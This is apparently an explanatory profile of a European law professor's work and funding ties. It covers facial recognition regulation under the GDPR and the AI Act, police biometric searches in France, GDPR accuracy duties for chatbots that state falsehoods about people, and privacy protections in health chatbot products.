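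The most controversial of these bodies was the EU's High-Level Group on access to data for effective law enforcement. The Commission and the Council of the EU launched it in 2023 because police forces said that encryption and the deletion of data were blocking their investigations. In 2024 it issued 42 recommendations, including EU rules that would require providers to keep certain data for the police, and "lawful access by design", meaning that companies should build services that let them comply with lawful requests for data.

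European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objected to the group's membership and conclusions. Officials from interior ministries and police forces dominated the discussions, while digital rights organisations had little part in them. EDRi also argued that a service cannot give the police access to encrypted messages without weakening security for everyone. The group's defenders replied that it wanted access without undermining encryption, but the recommendations did not show how engineers could do this. The EDPB shared some of the critics' concerns, warning in November 2024 that a broad duty to retain data would interfere seriously with people's rights and that the proposals must not weaken encryption.

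Christakis's biographies list him as an expert for the group but do not include his advice on encryption or data retention, so neither the recommendations nor the objections can fairly be attributed to him personally. The Future of Privacy Forum's page still lists the post as current, although the group completed its final report in November 2024.

### Ties to companies and think tanks

Some of his outside work has been for private organisations with an interest in the laws he studies. He is a senior fellow and board member of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is funded partly by technology companies. The International Center for Law & Economics describes him as a consultant and as data protection officer at Skopai, a Grenoble company that uses AI to analyse start-ups. Under the GDPR, a data protection officer advises an organisation on its obligations and monitors whether it complies, and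 the organisation may not tell the officer how to do that job.

Christakis's fullest disclosure of his consulting is his declaration of interests as a member of the National Digital Council (CNNum), which published its members' declarations in September 2018. He declared a contract with Microsoft and the consultancy CEIS from November 2017 to June 2018, which was still running when he joined the Council at the end of May. It covered the CLOUD Act, the EU's e-evidence plan and the Microsoft Ireland case, and he described himself as an independent expert. He also declared legal work since April 2017 for an international partnership on energy efficiency, under contract with the OECD and the International Energy Agency. According to the declaration, he taught at Université Paris 1 from 1999 and became a professor in Grenoble in 2002.

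The chair has its own industrial partners and shows their logos on its website, but does not explain in its presentation what they contribute. MIAI as a whole has reported contributions worth €5.8 million a year from 55 companies, but that figure does not show whether any of the money reached the law chair.

The chair's papers disclose some of their support. The 2020 launch editorial acknowledges the state grant to MIAI and adds that the views are the author's alone. *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges support from both MIAI and the Future of Privacy Forum. Christakis's biography at the front of the report mentions his fellowship at the Forum, so readers could see the connection, but the acknowledgement does not specify the amount or form of the support. The report also addresses a possible conflict involving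 the regulator, the CNIL, which Castelluccia joined in August 2021 while the project was under way. According to a note, he did the work separately from his role there.

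## What has he argued about AI regulation?

Christakis argues that lawmakers should judge each use of an AI technology separately, by the harm it can do. He developed this argument for facial recognition in public spaces, and has since taken a similar approach to chatbots' false statements and the health information people give chatbots.

### Facial recognition, use by use

In June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Christakis and his team at the chair started a project called "MAPping the use of Facial Recognition in public spaces in Europe" (MAPFRE). They planned six reports covering the EU and the UK, followed by an analysis of 25 cases. For each case they asked how the system worked, whether it respected human rights and data protection law, and whether the operator had assessed the risks beforehand and the results afterwards. The first three reports came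 out in May 2022.

Christakis and colleagues complained that journalists, activists and politicians tended to treat facial recognition as "a single monolithic bloc". They favoured the "use-by-use approach" that the CNIL had called for in 2019. They also thought Europe was debating new rules without having studied how regulators and courts applied the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. In their view, campaigners' studies did not fill this gap because they mixed facial recognition with other topics. A 2020 report by EDRi on "biometric mass surveillance", for instance, also dealt with spyware and with fingerprints in identity documents.

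The law itself caused part of the confusion. Under the GDPR, a facial image becomes biometric data only after technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Software that counts masked passengers doesn't identify anyone, so it falls outside the definition. Some lawmakers wanted to drop the identification requirement from the AI Act, but Christakis and colleagues found it hard to imagine the Act defining biometric data differently from data protection law. The final Act dropped the requirement, though a recital ties the term to the GDPR's definition.

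In the second report, Christakis and colleagues classified the uses by which faces the software compares.

| Function | What the software compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face verification | One face with one stored image | PARAFE passport gates at French borders |
| Face search | One face with a database | French police searches of the TAJ criminal records file |
| Large-scale matching | Everyone passing a camera with a watchlist | South Wales Police street cameras |
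| Targeted tracking | Everyone on camera with one wanted person | Nice Carnival trial |
| Face analysis | Nothing; it infers traits or emotions | iBorderCtrl, a lie-detection project for border checks |

A trial at two high schools in Nice and Marseille belongs in the first row. The regional council approved it in December 2018 to help staff control who came in. A pupil would present a badge while a camera took a picture. The software would compare the picture with the one image stored under the identity on the badge and return 1 for a match or 0 for a failure. The system would then check whether that pupil had permission to enter.

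This use is much more limited than scanning a crowd, but the administrative court in Marseille still found it unlawful and annulled the council's decision in February 2020. According to Statewatch's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France*, the court found that only the schools could have made such a decision, and that the pupils' consent did not satisfy the GDPR. The classification helps describe a system, but whether the system is lawful also depends on who runs it and who has to use it.

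### The limits of consent

The third report is about facial recognition used to give people access to a place or service. Christakis and colleagues examined seven cases in detail. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. Operators had relied on the exceptions for explicit consent and for substantial public interest, which needs a basis in law. Since both are exceptions, the operator has to prove that it meets the conditions.

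Almost every operator relied on consent, but the authors warned that consent is not "almighty". Pupils cannot freely refuse their school, and regulators in France and Sweden had rejected school trials of facial recognition for that reason. People who decline also need an alternative that is as available and effective as facial recognition. If an airport offers a fast gate to passengers who agree to a face scan and a slow queue to everyone else, those who choose the gate may not be consenting freely.

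The authors had trouble finding out whether the systems worked. Operators seemed to carry out impact assessments but did not publish them. For PARAFE, the speed figures came from its supplier, Thales, which put a facial check at 10 to 15 seconds and a fingerprint check at 30 to 45. The authors recommended that operators publish at least an outline of their assessments, test systems on site, and compare the results with ordinary methods.

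They also worried that national regulators would read the same law differently, and that French airports might have to refuse a boarding system that Frankfurt, Munich and Vienna allowed. They therefore asked in the report for EDPB guidance on central databases of faces. The EDPB issued guidance in May 2024, at the CNIL's request. It accepted facial recognition for boarding only where passengers keep control of their biometric data, either on their own device or in a central database with a key that only they hold.

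### What should the law ban?

Campaigners and regulators were making much broader demands when the reports came out. "Reclaim Your Face", a campaign by dozens of civil society groups, wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In June 2021 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had gone further by calling for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. They argued that such systems would end people's expectation of anonymity in public.

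Christakis and his colleagues warned that a ban on all "biometric recognition in public spaces" would probably also outlaw passport gates and other systems that people choose to use, so policymakers should make sure they intend this. They did not say that every use should be legal. Their warning about drafting applies to the two authorities' wording, but it is weaker against Reclaim Your Face, whose petition targeted "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses. Campaigners also objected to the use-by-use approach itself, arguing that trials get people accustomed to the technology and that police or companies can later put the same cameras to other uses. The CNIL shared the first worry, and Christakis and his colleagues quoted its warning that experiments must not have the purpose or effect of accustoming people to intrusive surveillance.

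The EU chose a narrower ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass a law to allow these uses, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each one. Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, inferring emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), and using biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation.

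Remote identification by shops and stadiums remains outside the ban and subject to the GDPR. The Act also lets police identify people in recorded footage, under the conditions for high-risk systems. An amendment delayed those conditions until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban does not cover voluntary access systems either, because the final definition of remote identification includes only the identification of people who take no active part. Christakis and colleagues had pointed out that the draft was unclear on access systems that search a database.

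The Act regulates AI according to how it is used, much as the MAPFRE team wanted. But the Commission's draft already did so a year before the reports appeared, so the resemblance does not show that the reports influenced the Act.

The last three reports do not seem to have appeared. In August 2026, the chair's page on the subject, *Facial Recognition*, still showed the third report as the latest. The missing reports were to cover criminal investigations, large-scale matching and face analysis, and the sixth was also to include the project's general recommendations. The project therefore reported in depth on access control, the most common use, but not on the police uses that caused most of the political argument.

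### Police searches in France

In January 2023, Christakis and Alexandre Lodie, a research fellow at the chair, released an article on a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had asked the court to strike down the rule that lets police run facial recognition searches on the TAJ file. The Law Enforcement Directive allows the police to process biometric data only where "strictly necessary", or "absolutely" necessary in the French text.

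On 26 April 2022 the court rejected the challenge. It considered the searches absolutely necessary, because the police hold too much data for officers to go through by hand, and proportionate to the aim of fighting crime. Christakis and Lodie concluded from the ruling and the position of Italy's data protection authority that states tend to accept facial recognition for identifying an individual after a crime. The EDPB and the draft AI Act also seemed to allow this, provided that national law authorised it and contained adequate safeguards. La Quadrature du Net called the practice massive and illegal surveillance in *The Council of State saves massive use of facial recognition* (2022).

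The French court's reasoning has looked weaker since 19 March 2026, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how police collect the photographs in the file. The case concerned a climate protester who was arrested in Paris in 2020 and refused to give the police fingerprints and a photograph. French law allowed officers to take them from anyone plausibly suspected of any offence. The EU court found this too broad to be strictly necessary and held that officers must give the person a reason, according to EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, which wrote that account, is not neutral, but Digital Watch's *EU court challenges French police data practices* reports the same finding on necessity.

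The judgment is about collecting photographs, so it does not make searching them unlawful. But the Conseil d'État had justified the searches by the size of the police's records, and the police may have had no right to take many of the TAJ's roughly nine million photographs. The searches have also become easier. Biometric Update's *French police use of real time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* reports that officers have had the tool on their phones since 2025, and quotes critics who call this illegal and gendarmes who reply that the file is closely monitored.

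### False statements by chatbots

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever is responsible for it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. In a customer file, someone can find the wrong entry and change it. But a chatbot's language model generates text by predicting the next piece from patterns in its training data. It may produce a plausible falsehood about a real person, and there may be no entry to correct.

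In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems. OpenAI had answered that it could prevent the error only by blocking all information about him, and that this would interfere with the public's right to be informed. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what data it held on him, and asked the authority to fine the company. Its lawyers argued that technology has to follow the law, and that a company may not use a system to produce information about people if the system cannot do so accurately.

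Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, argued that regulators should focus far more on chatbots' output than on the inside of the model. He took the idea largely from a July 2024 paper by the Hamburg data protection authority, which held that a language model contains no personal data because training turns text into numerical relationships between fragments of words. On this view, people could demand that a company correct a chatbot's output, but not the underlying model.

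Many critics objected that if personal data come out of a model, they must be in it. Christakis, who did not fully agree with Hamburg, concluded after talking to data scientists that some models may contain personal data and others may not, depending on how developers build and train them. A very large model trained on a small dataset, for example, could preserve all of it. But he thought his proposal worked either way, because the harm comes from the output and because repeatedly retraining a model is expensive and may not remove the error.

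He adopted the view of the British regulator, the ICO, that the required accuracy should depend on a tool's purpose. A tool that helps game designers invent stories may make things up about real people, but one that summarises customer complaints may not. He also compared chatbots with search engines. In its 2014 Google Spain judgment, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain results when a person asked, within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", but not to check every page in advance. A chatbot company could likewise keep a list of approved removal requests and suppress the matching answers. It could also detect the names of private individuals, check answers against reliable sources and warn users about mistakes.

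These measures did not yet solve the problem noyb had raised. Christakis wrote only that filters "might become able in the future" to remove one false detail about a public figure without blocking everything else. Until then, a well-known person has to choose between a false birth date and no answer at all. Christakis considered such an error harmless and fines for it excessive, but the GDPR's accuracy principle applies even without proof of harm. His paper also covers only companies that run both the model and the chatbot, which leaves out the many businesses that build services on someone else's model.

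Christakis disclosed that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, funded the paper. He called it an independent study and thanked one of Hamburg's critics for her comments. Still, filtering outputs is the cheaper solution for the association's members, and he took much of his account of their safeguards from their own documents.

noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, involved a much more serious error. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian man that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed in correct details about his family and home town. noyb argued that a disclaimer does not excuse such a statement and that hiding false information from users is not the same as correcting it. If the model does contain personal data, noyb has the better of this argument, since the false data would still be there behind the filter.

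Christakis finished his paper before the EDPB adopted its opinion on AI models on 17 December 2024, so he could only predict that the opinion might influence the debate. The EDPB declined to treat all models as anonymous. Under its opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case, which contradicts Hamburg's general rule but is close to Christakis's view.

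Regulators have partly moved toward his position on outputs. The ICO kept its purpose-based approach in its December 2024 consultation response. In February 2025 the CNIL accepted output filters where retraining a model would be disproportionate. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over the legal basis for training and a lack of transparency, and OpenAI appealed. The Austrian authority passed noyb's first complaint to its Irish counterpart, and no final decision on it is known.

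The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that developing and operating AI could count as a "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a balancing test. Another change would let companies keep sensitive data in an AI system if removing it would take disproportionate effort. It isn't clear whether Christakis supports these changes. His 2024 paper did not cover the legal basis for training, so it gives little indication of his view.

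### Health chatbots and the missing Europeans

In early March 2026 Christakis published a study of what chatbot companies do with their users' conversations. He proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations. The company would not train on them, show advertising in them, or use what it learned from them in other chats. It would delete them after a fixed period, minimize and record staff access, and use strong encryption. He then discovered that OpenAI had launched something similar in January, and that four other companies were following.

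In *The Health AI Agent Rush*, Christakis (2026) compared the health products of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity with his six requirements. He used the companies' public documents and press reports up to 22 March and did not test the products, so the comparison shows what the companies promised. Most of the products connect a chatbot to a user's medical records and data from apps or fitness trackers. Amazon's can also book appointments and arrange prescription renewals.

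None of the five met the full standard. Only Perplexity gave any detail on how long it kept data, and none used encryption that would stop the company itself from reading the data. In his summary, Christakis credits all five with promising not to train on health data and with keeping it separate, but his table lists Amazon as training on "abstracted patterns" and Anthropic as having documented no separate memory for health conversations. He also points out that companies can change these promises at any time, and that the main US health privacy law does not generally cover data that consumers give directly to a technology company.

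All five products were unavailable in Europe, leaving Europeans without either their privacy protections or their connection to medical records. Christakis blames the connection, which brings in the GDPR's strict rules on health data and possibly the EU's rules on medical devices and high-risk AI. He argues that the privacy protections would raise no such problem, so companies could offer them to everyone now and add the connection to medical records wherever the law allows. About 230 million people already ask ChatGPT about health every week, most of them presumably without connecting any records.

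The proposal is attractive, but the law is less certain than he suggests. OpenAI has not explained the exclusion, so his account of its reasons is an inference. Health details typed into an ordinary chat can also be health data under the GDPR, and a company that offered a special mode for them would struggle to deny knowing that it processed them. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, avoids the issue by telling users not to enter such information, but many enter it anyway.

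Christakis does not want to keep the full products out of Europe. He accepts that access to a user's records can make a chatbot's advice safer, because without them it may recommend exercise that is dangerous for someone with a heart condition. He suggests letting companies try the products under supervision in the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes. He is more worried that researchers will need permits from special bodies to use Europe's new public health data system, while a private company could learn much the same from its customers' data with only their consent.

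Christakis returned to Sealed Mode in June 2026 in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, which examines how chatbot conversations can reach the police, governments, opposing parties in lawsuits and hackers. In one copyright case, a court had ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million conversations. His nineteen recommendations combine legal and company rules with technical design, because a company cannot easily hand over what it cannot read. Meta had launched a WhatsApp mode of this kind on 13 May, which he saw as vindicating his idea. But he acknowledged that a company that cannot read a conversation also cannot step in when a user is planning to hurt someone.
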